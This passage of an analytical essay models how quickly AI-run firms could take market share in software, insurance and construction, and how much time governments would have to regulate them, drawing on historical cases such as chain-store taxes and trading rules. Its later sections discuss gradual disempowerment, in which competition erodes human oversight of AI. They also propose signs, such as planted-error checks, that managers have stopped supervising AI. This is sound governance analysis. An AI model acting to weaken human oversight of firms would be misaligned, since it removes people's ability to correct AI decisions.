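| Dutch and English East India companies | Ships leaving Europe for Asia, 1602 to mid-1610s | 0.23 | 19 years | Conversion by merger, then growth |
| Five largest grocery chains | US grocery sales, 1919–30 | 0.20 | 22 years | Growth through new branches |
| Weaving factories | British cotton weavers, 1813–33 | 0.16 | 27 years | Entry and growth |
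| Supermarkets | US grocery sales, 1935–77 | 0.15 | 30 years | Entry, then conversion |
| Online ordering | US retail sales, 2000–14 | 0.14 | 30 years | Growth and conversion |
| Steel minimills | US hot-rolled bar, 1977–2002 | 0.10 | 42 years | Entry |
| Small farms in place of plantations | Farms in 1,091 Southern counties, 1860–70 | 0.08 | 57 years | Conversion, as owners divided their land |
| Discount stores | All US retail sales, 1960–97 | 0.05 | 84 years | Growth through new branches |
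| Firms with more than one shop | All US retail sales, 1948–97 | 0.03 | 164 years | Growth through new branches |

The median takeover time is 30 years, close to the 26 years that Fisher and Pry's data give for products and processes. Nearly every row covers a form that succeeded, so the median can't be used to estimate a new form's chance of succeeding.

### Choosing comparable cases

A forecaster should choose historical cases by how their markets work, because markets that look alike can behave very differently. An AI-run insurer needs a license and a reserve of capital to pay claims, so an online shop may be a poor comparison even if both sell through a website. The forecaster should compare how hard it is for customers to switch, what a firm must build before it can serve one more customer, whether the law restricts the new form of firm, and whether incumbents can adopt it.

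It is best to answer these questions for the sector before looking at the rates, because someone who has seen the rates may pick the case that gives the result they expect. If the answers point to different cases, the slower case is usually the better guide. For example, bond investors could easily send their orders elsewhere, but dealers kept the market because someone still had to supply the capital.

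Unlike earlier kinds of firms, an AI-run firm could copy its managers. The closest comparison is trading software, which sets prices by itself and which a firm can install on as many machines as it likes. Although the software was easy to copy and customers could switch easily, algorithms took about twelve years, rather than two or three, to go from almost nothing to around half of US share trading.

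### The argument for rapid spread

The case for a takeover much faster than the median rests on five premises:

1. AI-run firms will be cheaper than firms run by people.
2. Owners can copy a successful AI-run firm at will.
3. New firms can enter the market freely.
4. Incumbents cannot convert in time.
5. Customers and suppliers will accept firms run by AI.

New firms will displace incumbents quickly only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 17%. The actual chance is probably higher, because very capable AI would make several of the premises more likely at once. If only the premise about incumbents is false, AI-run firms could still spread quickly, but many of them would be incumbents that had switched to being run by AI.

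Patel expects the cost of filling a job to fall to the cost of the computing it uses (*What fully automated firms will look like*). Binder notes that AI is already far cheaper than people at tasks such as transcription and routine translation (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026).

The main objection is that computing is scarce. Suppose a conventional firm spends $100 on each unit of output and an AI-run firm spends $70, of which $10 is computing. If AI-run firms all expand at once and their demand triples the price of computing, their cost per unit rises to $90 and they lose two thirds of their advantage. Suppliers of AI models could have a similar effect. Chatterji and colleagues point out that if only a few companies control the best models, firms that depend on them will face higher costs and lower margins.

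**Copying.** Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. The owners of an AI-run firm could copy its entire staff, try the copies in different markets, and duplicate the ones that did best. Chatterji and colleagues add that copying an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, also copies skills the model can't explain.

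Copying staff doesn't supply buildings or equipment, however. In Peterka's formula, s is the saving per unit divided by the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. Suppose a software firm and a warehouse each save $2 a unit by letting AI run them. For each unit of yearly output, both need $10 of recruiting and training, but the software firm needs only $2 of equipment while the warehouse needs $30 of buildings and machines. If copying removes the $10, the software firm's s rises from 0.17 to 1.0 and its takeover time falls from 26 years to just over four. The warehouse's takeover time falls only from 88 years to 66.

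A lack of data could also make copying harder. Patel's example is that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model, or the driving data used to train it, without stealing them.

Money for new firms is plentiful. *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale* (Teo, 2026) cites a KPMG estimate that US venture investment reached $144.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with AI accounting for a substantial share of the largest deals.

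Liability is a stronger barrier. If a roof collapses, the victims will seek compensation, and a new firm with few assets may not have enough to pay them. Customers may therefore insist on insurance that the firm can't get without a record of safe work. Where the law requires a licensed professional to approve each design, the firm also can't grow faster than it can find professionals to do this, even if it can copy everything else it needs.

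**Conversion.** Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of steps that turn inputs into a finished product. When a firm has many steps, changing the network is expensive, and the people able to design a better one must take time away from their current work. But incumbents can buy the same AI models as newcomers, so a newcomer's lead may last only until incumbents reorganize.

**Acceptance.** Customers may not care who runs a firm if they can check its work immediately. They have more reason to care when buying life insurance, because they may not learn for decades whether the firm keeps its promises. Investors might hesitate too. Patel warns that AI managers would know everything about the firm while outside shareholders would know almost nothing.

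AI could also weaken customers' loyalty to incumbents. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI shopping agents would never tire of looking for bargains. A driver who hasn't compared car insurers for ten years might have an agent compare them at every renewal, which would raise s even if AI-run insurers didn't become cheaper.

### Decades or years

Earlier technologies spread slowly, which is a reason to expect AI-run firms to do the same. In Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Jason Crawford notes that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, yet farmers were still plowing with horses two hundred years later. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not grindstones, and it burned so much fuel that it was economical mainly at coal mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred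 in ships and locomotives. Railroads at first increased the number of horses, because horses still had to carry goods from the station to farms and houses.

Crawford guesses that the shift to an AI-based economy will take decades. Some of the essay's evidence is out of date, since it describes AI with little memory or ability to plan. Its argument that people have to redesign whole systems around a new technology is less dated, because more capable AI doesn't by itself rewrite contracts, replace equipment or change the law.

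Binder estimates a much faster spread because the estimate starts from a later point, when AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder thinks current systems are not close to that point. Once AI reached it, robots could supply physical labor. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder then used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured its own robot workers. Output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested as much as possible, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. But the first doubling of the whole economy's output would take several years, because few such robots exist and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce.

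Binder answers two common objections: that people will still be needed for some tasks, and that adoption will be slow. On the first, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if it needs years of training. On the second, Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. But a few years could make a large difference to a forecast of when AI-run insurers will have half their market.

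Output could also grow without displacing existing companies, because they could own the robots. Suppose instead that AI-run firms owned all the automated production and the rest of the economy stood still. If automated production doubled every year, s would be 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and the takeover time would be about six years. If it doubled every 20 months, s would be 0.42 and the takeover time would be about eleven years. So even in Binder's economy, AI-run firms would take over at roughly the speed of the fastest cases in the historical table.

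### Estimates for three sectors

Online software services, insurance and construction differ in how much of their work AI could do. As an invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of office work, including management, by 60%. Suppose also that office work accounts for 80% of costs at a software company, 25% at an insurer, which spends most of its money on claims, and 15% at a construction company, which spends most on materials and site work. Total costs would fall by 48% at the software company, 15% at the insurer and 9% at the construction company.

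If growth responded to these savings as strongly as it did among young high-tech manufacturers in the 1990s, s would be 0.26 for software, 0.07 for insurance and 0.04 for construction. Those figures exclude new firms and conversion, so the middle estimates below are about twice as high. The number of years is 4.60 divided by s.

| Sector | Low: s and years from 1% to 50% | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
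| Online software services | 0.15, 31 years | 0.5, 9 years | 1.5, 3 years |
| Insurance | 0.05, 92 years | 0.15, 31 years | 0.5, 9 years |
| Construction | 0.03, 153 years | 0.07, 66 years | 0.15, 31 years |

A software company can serve another customer by renting more computing power, and it rarely needs a license. The middle rate is close to the rate at which rivals took market share from the New York Stock Exchange. The low rate, similar to that of supermarkets, would apply if business customers stayed with their current suppliers because moving their data and retraining their staff cost too much. The high rate would require AI agents to move the data for them. Only the last months of the German bond futures contest were faster.

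Car and home insurance usually comes up for renewal every year, so customers can switch regularly. But an insurer must hold capital against claims. If it needs $300,000 for every $1 million of yearly premiums, growing from $10 million to $1 billion in premiums requires nearly $300 million in additional capital, however cheaply it can copy its staff. The low rate matches the growth gap among mature American factories and assumes that regulators require human approval for important decisions. The middle rate is close to that of online ordering, which also spread partly through existing firms. The high rate assumes that regulators accept AI management and large insurers convert within a few years.

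AI-run firms would spread more slowly in construction because AI can plan a building but can't lay the bricks without robots. Each site is also different, and the company depends on permits and subcontractors. The low estimate is the rate at which multi-shop retail firms spread, and the middle estimate is somewhat below the rate for steel minimills. Reaching the high estimate would probably require capable robots, or the largest contractors quickly becoming AI-run.

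These times hold only if AI-run firms eventually succeed and no ceiling stops them short of the whole market. They are also measured from a 1% market share, and AI-run firms almost certainly have far less than that in any of these sectors. At a constant s, going from 0.01% to 1% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%. Starting from 0.01% would therefore double every figure in the table.

### If the advantage keeps growing

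Most historical forms improved slowly after they appeared, whereas AI is improving quickly. Suppose s starts at s₀ and doubles every d years. Then

s = s₀·2^(t/d)

and the log-odds gained after t years are the integral of s,

(s₀d/ln 2)·(2^(t/d) − 1)

Going from 1% to 50% requires a gain of 4.595. Setting the expression equal to that and solving for t gives

t = d·log₂[1 + 4.595·(ln 2)/(s₀d)]

With s₀ at 0.15 and d at two years, the form would take 7.1 years to reach half the market, compared with 31 if s never changed. After five years it would have only 7%. A forecaster who fitted a straight line through the log-odds at the start and in year 5 would expect it to take another six years to reach half, but it would take only two.

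By the end of those seven years, s would be 1.7, above even the high estimate for software. Few markets could change that fast, so a realistic forecast includes an upper limit on s.

| Starting s | Doubling time | Highest s allowed | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Never doubles | 0.15 | 31 |
| 0.15 | 4 years | No limit | 11 |
| 0.15 | 2 years | No limit | 7 |
| 0.15 | 2 years | 0.5 | 11 |
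| 0.03 | 2 years | No limit | 12 |
| 0.03 | 2 years | 0.15 | 33 |

The last two rows could describe construction. If nothing limits s, a sector with a slow start reaches 50% only about four years after one that started five times as fast. If s can't exceed 0.15, the estimate stays at about three decades even if AI improves rapidly. Forecasters should therefore study what limits s in a sector at least as carefully as how fast AI is improving.

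### Why longer tasks don't give a value for s

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updates this measure for the evaluation group METR and adds much longer tasks. With the earlier tasks, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to a May 2026 notice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

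The trend is good evidence that the advantage of AI-run firms could grow, but using the same doubling time for s would be a mistake. If s started at 0.15 and doubled every four months, AI-run firms would go from 1% to 50% of a market in about two years. By then s would be 9.7, well above the 5.7 at which the German bond futures market tipped.

One reason is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. METR says that most of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them automatically. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic score. The task times are for someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the project might need much less time. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

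Models do worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Running a firm involves many decisions that need judgment, including which products to drop and whom to trust with credit.

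Performance inside companies also lags behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from models' benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing. If it instead stayed constant, work inside companies would remain about five doublings behind the benchmark, or about 20 months at four months per doubling.

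Even an accurate time horizon isn't enough to calculate a cost saving. In the construction example, office work was 15% of costs, so AI that did all of it for free would save only 15%. With the response used for the three sectors, that saving alone couldn't raise s above 0.07. Progress in AI can also have little effect on costs for years and then a large one, for instance when agents first become reliable enough to work without a person checking each step. Imas and colleagues' model of coordination allows for such a sudden change.

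### New firms or converted incumbents

AI-run firms could take half of a market while new companies had very little of it. Let g be the growth gap between AI-run firms and the rest, and let c be the fraction of the remaining conventional firms' sales that converts each year. Then the AI-run share x changes by

dx/dt = gx(1 − x) + c(1 − x)

In the table, all of the starting 1% belongs to new companies, and converted incumbents grow as fast as they do.

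| Growth gap (g) | Converting each year (c) | Years from 1% to 50% | New companies' share at the end | Converted incumbents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 46 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 16 | 3% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 9 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.2% | 8.5 | 36% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 6 | 11% | 39% |

Conversion has such a large effect because incumbents start with 99% of the market. If 2% of their sales convert in the first year, the converted sales are already about twice those of the new companies. Where the growth gap is small, conversion matters far more than a modest improvement in AI-run firms' costs.

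The evidence suggests that in most sectors, AI-run firms would emerge mainly through the conversion of existing firms. Incumbents already have customers, licenses, capital and data, and they can use the same AI models as newcomers. In earlier transitions, large companies adopted divisional management and established shops began selling online. Insurance fits this pattern well because a new insurer would have to raise the capital that existing insurers already hold.

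New companies have a better chance in software, where they need little capital and customers can try a product in an afternoon. Teo cites research on more than 2,900 start-ups in which companies built around AI tended to have smaller workforces and fewer layers of management. This is evidence that they organize differently, but not that they are taking customers from incumbents.

Conversion could still be slow, because the managers who would have to approve it might lose their jobs. Floor traders who were members of their exchanges often opposed automation for the same reason. But an investor who buys a company can convert it without persuading its managers, as Skyfall did with its three online businesses. Many incumbents may also stop halfway, letting AI handle daily operations while people still make the main decisions. Such a company wouldn't count as AI-run, although it might have cut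 most of the jobs that an AI-run company would.

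## How much time governments would have to act

The governance window is the time a government has before a new kind of firm becomes too entrenched to reshape. Detecting the new form, passing a law and enforcing it all use up part of that window. Suppose these steps take eight years in total, starting when the form has 1% of a market. When the law takes hold, the form will have 3% of the market if its displacement rate is 0.15, the middle estimate for AI-run insurers. It will have 36% at the middle estimate for software companies (0.5), and over 99% at the high estimate for software companies (1.5).

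### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change at first, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time people understand the effects, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The effects of new kinds of firm are also hard to predict. Harris (2009) points out in *The Private Origins of the Private Company* that before the mid-nineteenth century, British lawmakers, jurists and economists did not imagine that companies could be small or private. Once anyone could form a company with limited liability, small companies replaced many partnerships, family firms and even sole proprietors. A lawmaker who had tried to regulate the effects of companies in advance would have planned for the wrong effects.

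Waiting is also risky. Harré (2025) suggests in *From Firms to Computation* that early decisions about AI regulation may have long-lasting consequences for who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. By that standard, requiring firms to report how much of their business is managed by AI is a safer first step than a ban, because a government can drop the requirement later without having forced any firms to close.

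### How the time gets used up

Governments are slow to detect a new kind of firm when official statistics classify firms by industry and not by how they are run. Suppose a statistics office surveys 1,000 firms and finds that ten are AI-run. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. At a displacement rate of 0.5, the share would take nearly three years to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. If the estimate of 1% is correct but takes two years to publish, the share will have reached about 2.7% by then.

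Governments can make rules much faster when an agency already has the power it needs. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved trading pauses for individual stocks about five weeks later, because it didn't have to wait for Congress. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

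Enforcement can add years more, since firms challenge new laws in court. American chain stores did this successfully in the 1920s.

### British company law

Parliament passed the Bubble Act in 1720. For the next 105 years, founders could legally form a joint-stock company in England only with a charter or an act of Parliament, according to *Political Economy, Interest Groups, Legal Institutions* (Harris 1997).

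Scholars disagree about how much the Bubble Act slowed the spread of joint-stock companies. Harris (1994) found in *The Bubble Act* that it was special-interest legislation for the South Sea Company, which was then converting the national debt, and that its legal and economic effects were limited. Others argue that it kept many young firms from selling transferable shares to a broad public. Either way, the Act stayed in force for more than a century, long after it had served one company's short-term interest.

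Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in July 1825 through *6 George 4 c.91*, which gave the Crown additional powers to grant charters, but founders still had to ask for one. In 1844 Parliament let companies incorporate by registering. It added limited liability in 1855 and brought the rules together in the Companies Act of 1862. The number of companies then grew quickly. Harris (2000), in *Industrializing English Law*, describes the law of business organization as remarkably stagnant until 1844, despite the Industrial Revolution. A government can therefore miss its chance to help a useful kind of firm as well as to restrain a harmful one.

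### Chain stores

If the five largest American grocery chains grew as fast before 1919 as in the six years after, they passed 1% of grocery sales in about 1911. The campaign against chains had already begun by then. In 1903, the grocers' national association was discussing a law against discounts for large retailers (Levinson 2011, *Monopoly in Chains*).

Missouri's legislature considered the first tax on chain stores in 1923, according to *The Anti-Chain Store Movement and the Politics of Consumption* (Scroop, 2008). Four states passed such taxes in 1927, when the five chains had about 17% of grocery sales, but courts struck them down. The Supreme Court upheld a tax based on the number of stores in 1931, when the five chains had 29%. After the chains reached 1% of grocery sales, states took about 16 years to pass a tax and about 20 to have one upheld. States then moved quickly, and 26 of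 them passed anti-chain laws between 1931 and 1937.

Levinson reports that some of the taxes took half the profits of an average chain grocery store. Because the taxes were charged per store, they also gave chains another reason to replace small shops with supermarkets, which threatened small grocers too. If a state charged $500 a store, a chain with 150 small shops would owe $75,000, but it would owe only $5,000 if it replaced them with ten supermarkets that sold just as much. It is unclear how much the taxes contributed to A&P's conversion to supermarkets.

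In 1935, Representative Wright Patman introduced a bill to limit large buyers' discounts, and Congress passed it the next year as the Robinson–Patman Act. *Stop Making Sense* (Kobayashi and Muris, 2026) reports that the wholesalers' trade association wrote the original bill and that the bill's sponsors had to weaken it to get it passed. Patman also proposed a federal tax on chain stores, which failed in 1938.

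The Act seems to have hurt the chains. Shares in grocery chains lost 58% of their value on average between the bill's introduction and December 1937, while the Dow Jones index rose 8%. Levinson treats the fall as an effect of the Act, but supermarkets and state taxes were also hurting the chains. *Winners and Losers under the Robinson-Patman Act* (Ross, 1984) provides better evidence. According to ProMarket's *The Needless Desertion of Robinson-Patman* (2022), which favors reviving the Act, the 1984 study found a shift of profits away from powerful buyers but did not examine prices.

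Levinson calls the campaign against chain stores a stunning success because it preserved so many independent grocers. The country had 585,980 food stores in 1929 and 504,439 in 1948, then lost nearly a third of them over the next decade. Kobayashi and Muris write that the chains had clearly won by the 1970s. Both accounts are consistent with the law having delayed the chains' growth without stopping it.

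The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), an advocacy group, argues that the Act protected independents for longer, and that they kept more than half of grocery sales until the government stopped enforcing it in the early 1980s. But on Ellickson's figures, chains would have passed half of the grocery trade in about 1968 if they grew steadily after 1948. ILSR may be counting small chains as independents.

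The campaign also changed the chains, which sought unions and farm cooperatives as allies against the anti-chain laws. According to Scroop, Paul Ingram and Hayagreeva Rao argue that A&P was "a changed organization" after its workforce unionized and it gave up some of its market power to protect farmers. So a government that can't stop a new kind of firm from spreading may still be able to influence how those firms treat workers and suppliers, as long as their owners need political support.

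### Sales tax on online orders

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992) that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. The case concerned a mail-order company, but the rule later gave online sellers an unintended advantage. With a 7% tax, a $100 item cost $107 at a local shop and often $100 online. Buyers legally owed the tax themselves but rarely paid it.

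Congress could have changed the rule at any time. The Senate passed a bill to change it in 2013, but the House never did. The Court overturned *Quill* in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in June 2018. Online orders made up nearly 10% of retail sales by then, and had passed 1% more than 17 years earlier. Amazon was already collecting tax on its own sales in every state with a statewide sales tax. The old rule had sped up the growth of online retail for most of that time, and the Court's decision came too late to reverse that growth.

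### Trading rules

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended the protection of manual price quotes and helped the New York Stock Exchange's rivals take most of the trading in shares listed there.

The SEC was slower to regulate the firms that did the trading. It proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November, and most of the rule took effect in July 2011. The rule made brokers check customers' orders for errors and excessive risk before the orders reached an exchange. If algorithms had 1% of US share trading in 1997, the SEC adopted the rule 13 years later, when high-frequency firms had more than half of the market. By then it was far too late to limit their share, but the SEC could still require safeguards because the orders had to pass through brokers it already regulated.

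The European Union took longer. MiFID II, a law on financial markets, requires firms to test their trading algorithms and requires high-frequency firms to obtain authorization. The European Commission proposed it in 2011, and it took effect in January 2018.

| Law or ruling | New form's share at about that time | Effect on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble Act, 1720 | Unknown | Slowed it, perhaps only slightly |
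| Company laws of 1844–62 | Unknown | Sped it up |
| First state taxes on chains, 1927 | Five largest chains: 17% of grocery sales | Little, because courts struck them down |
| Robinson–Patman Act, 1936 | Five largest chains: about 26% of grocery sales | Probably slowed it |
| *Quill*, 1992 | Online sales: almost none | Sped it up |
| Regulation NMS, 2005 | Rivals of the New York Stock Exchange: 21% | Sped it up |
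| Market access rule, 2010 | High-frequency firms: over half of US share trading | Too late to limit it, but added safeguards |
| *Wayfair*, 2018 | Online orders: nearly 10% of retail sales | Too late to undo most of its advantage |

### What a delay would mean for AI-run firms

If a kind of firm starts with 1% of a market, the log-odds of its share after a delay of D years are −4.595 + sD. The table gives the corresponding shares.

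| Delay after the form reaches 1% | s = 0.15 | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 4 years | 1.8% | 7% | 80% |
| 8 years | 3% | 36% | over 99% |
| 15 years | 9% | 95% | over 99% |

The first chain taxes, the market access rule and *Wayfair* came 13 to 17 years after the 1% mark, so eight years is not a pessimistic assumption. However, the people behind these measures were not always trying to act quickly.

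The time left also depends on the market share at which a kind of firm becomes entrenched, which varies. An exchange can become almost impossible to dislodge once it has half of a market, while states were still taxing chains that had more than a quarter of their market. The next table assumes that AI-run firms become entrenched at 25% and that a law takes eight years. A negative number means that the law comes too late.

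| Sector | Years from 1% to 25%: middle rate | High rate | Years to spare: middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online software services | 7 | 2 | −1 | −6 |
| Insurance | 23 | 7 | 15 | −1 |
| Construction | 50 | 23 | 42 | 15 |

A government could therefore have plenty of time to act in construction and none in software, so a single timetable for the whole economy would suit few sectors. All of these times could be shorter if existing firms convert to AI management. If an insurer with 10% of its market hands its management over to AI, AI-run firms gain ten percentage points of market share in a year, however fast they were growing before.

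Earlier detection would give governments more time to act, but it would add the least when AI-run firms spread fastest. A government that noticed these firms at 0.1% of a market instead of 1% would gain 15 years at a rate of 0.15, nearly five years at 0.5 and a year and a half at 1.5.

### Laws that already apply to AI-run firms

Many countries require human directors. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows only humans on a company's board. Australia has the same rule for directors, and Germany has it for the managers who run a company. Britain requires at least one human director. These laws do little to stop human directors from approving whatever an AI system recommends. Directors generally have a duty to use their own judgment, but it would be hard to prove in court that they hadn't.

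Other legal forms may restrict AI-run firms less. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under American law, a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in control, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from serving as company directors or managers. Banning AI personhood would do little by itself to restrict AI-run firms, because a company is already a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and sue, so the AI system that manages it doesn't need rights of its own.

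The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from suppliers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and restrict their sale. It can fine a supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting a model could affect every AI-run firm that depends on it. But these powers don't let the Commission decide how much of a company AI may manage, or act against a firm merely for using another company's model to run its business.

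Separate parts of the Act cover high-risk uses, which include hiring, managing workers, and setting prices for life and health insurance. A firm that uses AI for these purposes must assign competent people to oversee it. An AI-run life insurer would therefore need people to oversee how it sets prices, while a software company could let AI set prices and choose products without human oversight.

### Whether competition would erode human control

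If governments become less able to act, market share may be the wrong measure of how much time they have left. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments could lose this ability without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People have influence because they can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because firms depend on their labor and states on their taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces human labor, that dependence weakens. Competition then pushes firms to hand over more decisions, since a firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than its rivals. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers pay taxes and meet safety standards for workers but not for AI systems. Firms that grow rich this way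 can use their money to influence politics, which makes the process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence.

One reply is that competition is often too weak to do much harm to firms that keep people in charge. Suppose oversight raises a firm's costs by 3%. Even if the market responded as strongly as it did among young high-tech manufacturers in the 1990s, s would be 0.012, and firms without oversight would take about 370 years to take over. If oversight raised costs by 50%, they would take 27 years. The argument that competition will displace firms with human oversight is therefore much stronger if oversight slows the whole firm down than if it means checking a few major decisions.

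Another reply is that a government can require the same oversight of every firm, so no domestic rival gains by dropping it. Voluntary restraint would be much less reliable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why, using a model in which laid-off workers spend less on the products of the industry that employed them.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does. Each time a firm automates a task, the industry loses $35 of sales because the displaced worker spends less. The firm saves $70 but bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or $3.50, so it gains $66.50. The ten firms together gain only $35. Suppose also that each further task is harder to automate, with the extra cost rising steadily from zero for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm then automates 66.5% of its tasks, although each would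 earn more if all ten stopped at 35%.

No firm gains by stopping early, even if it knows what the others will do. A tax of $31.50 on each automated task would bring automation down to 35%. But that result depends on how much spending the industry loses, which would be hard for a government to measure. If displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well, the loss would disappear and the right tax would be zero.

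Kulveit and colleagues' claim about politics is harder to test. Governments could use AI to strengthen oversight, as Estonia does in the fictional scenario *Looking back from 2041*, where its automated regulators keep up with automated companies. But in most countries in that scenario, regulators adopt new technology more slowly than the firms they regulate, partly because of organized lobbying. People might also keep control by owning AI-run firms. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could stay rich and still lose influence, because AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions.

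### The case against acting early

Early rules can protect incumbents at customers' expense. Levinson estimates that A&P charged 10% to 15% less than a typical independent grocer, and that working-class families in the 1920s spent a third of their budgets on groceries. A law that kept A&P out of town would have cost a family that bought all its groceries from independents roughly an extra 3% to 5% of its budget for the same food. Such laws benefited a well-organized and easily identified group of grocers at the expense of scattered families.

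Courts can also apply a rule in a way that harms the competition it was supposed to protect. *Antitrust's Least Glorious Hour* (Blair and DePasquale, 2014) describes how Utah Pie, a local bakery, began selling frozen pies in Salt Lake City in 1957 and undercut three national companies, which then cut their own prices. By 1961 all four were charging 30% to 43% less than in 1958, sales had more than quadrupled, and Utah Pie was still the largest seller. Yet in 1967 the Supreme Court ruled against the three companies under the Robinson–Patman Act, because they had charged less in Salt Lake City than elsewhere.

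Enforcement of the Act often fell on the small businesses it was supposed to help. Of 564 companies named in federal complaints between 1961 and 1974, more than 60% had yearly sales below $5 million, and only 36 had sales of $100 million or more.

Rules for AI-run firms could favor large incumbents in a similar way. If human review of an AI system's decisions cost every firm $2 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 40% for a start-up with $5 million. Large companies could still convert to being run by AI, but few new firms could enter.

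Supporters of the chain-store laws dispute the claim that the laws raised prices for customers. ProMarket points out that no systematic study has found that the Robinson–Patman Act did so. Some supporters also argue that when a manufacturer gives a large chain a discount, it recovers the money by charging small shops more. Kobayashi and Muris answer that a manufacturer that could profitably charge small shops more would do so even without giving chains a discount. They accept that discounts for large buyers leave small ones paying more in some economic models, but not in others.

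Low prices were also not the only aim. *The Anti-Chain Store Movement, Localist Ideology* recounts the view of Justice Louis Brandeis and others that concentrated economic power threatened democratic citizenship. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about AI. Someone who shares it might accept higher prices to keep people in charge, but should still ask whether a given rule does that or only protects existing firms.

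A government could avoid some of these problems by passing a law in advance that applies only once AI-run firms reach a set share of a market. Suppose the trigger is 5% and enforcement begins a year after it is reached. At a displacement rate of 0.5, AI-run firms would have 8% of the market when enforcement began, compared with 36% if the law took effect eight years after they reached 1%. At a rate of 1.5, they would have 19% instead of over 99%. If they never reached 5%, the law would never apply. Someone would have to measure the share, however, which would require firms to report whether people or AI make their decisions.

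### Signs that a window is closing

Market share alone would give a late warning in a sector where AI-run firms were spreading fast. Governments could also track the following measures.

| What to measure | Sign that the window is closing |
|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the log-odds of AI-run firms' share | It grows from one year to the next |
| Sales of incumbents that convert | A few conversions move more of the market than all the new firms together |
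| AI recommendations that managers change or reject | The proportion falls close to zero |
| Staff who could run the firm without AI | Too few remain to keep it open during an outage |
| Companies that supply the AI models | One or two supply most of a sector, so restricting a model would halt essential services |
| Where firms register | Firms move to places with weaker rules as soon as a government proposes stricter ones |
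| Tax revenue and lobbying | The government comes to depend on AI-run firms for much of its income |

Several of these signs have innocent explanations. Managers may reject fewer recommendations because the AI system has improved, or because they have stopped reading them. An inspector could check which by planting errors in the recommendations. If managers caught 18 of 20 planted errors one year and 5 of 20 the next, they would no longer be supervising the system, even if the firm's results had improved.
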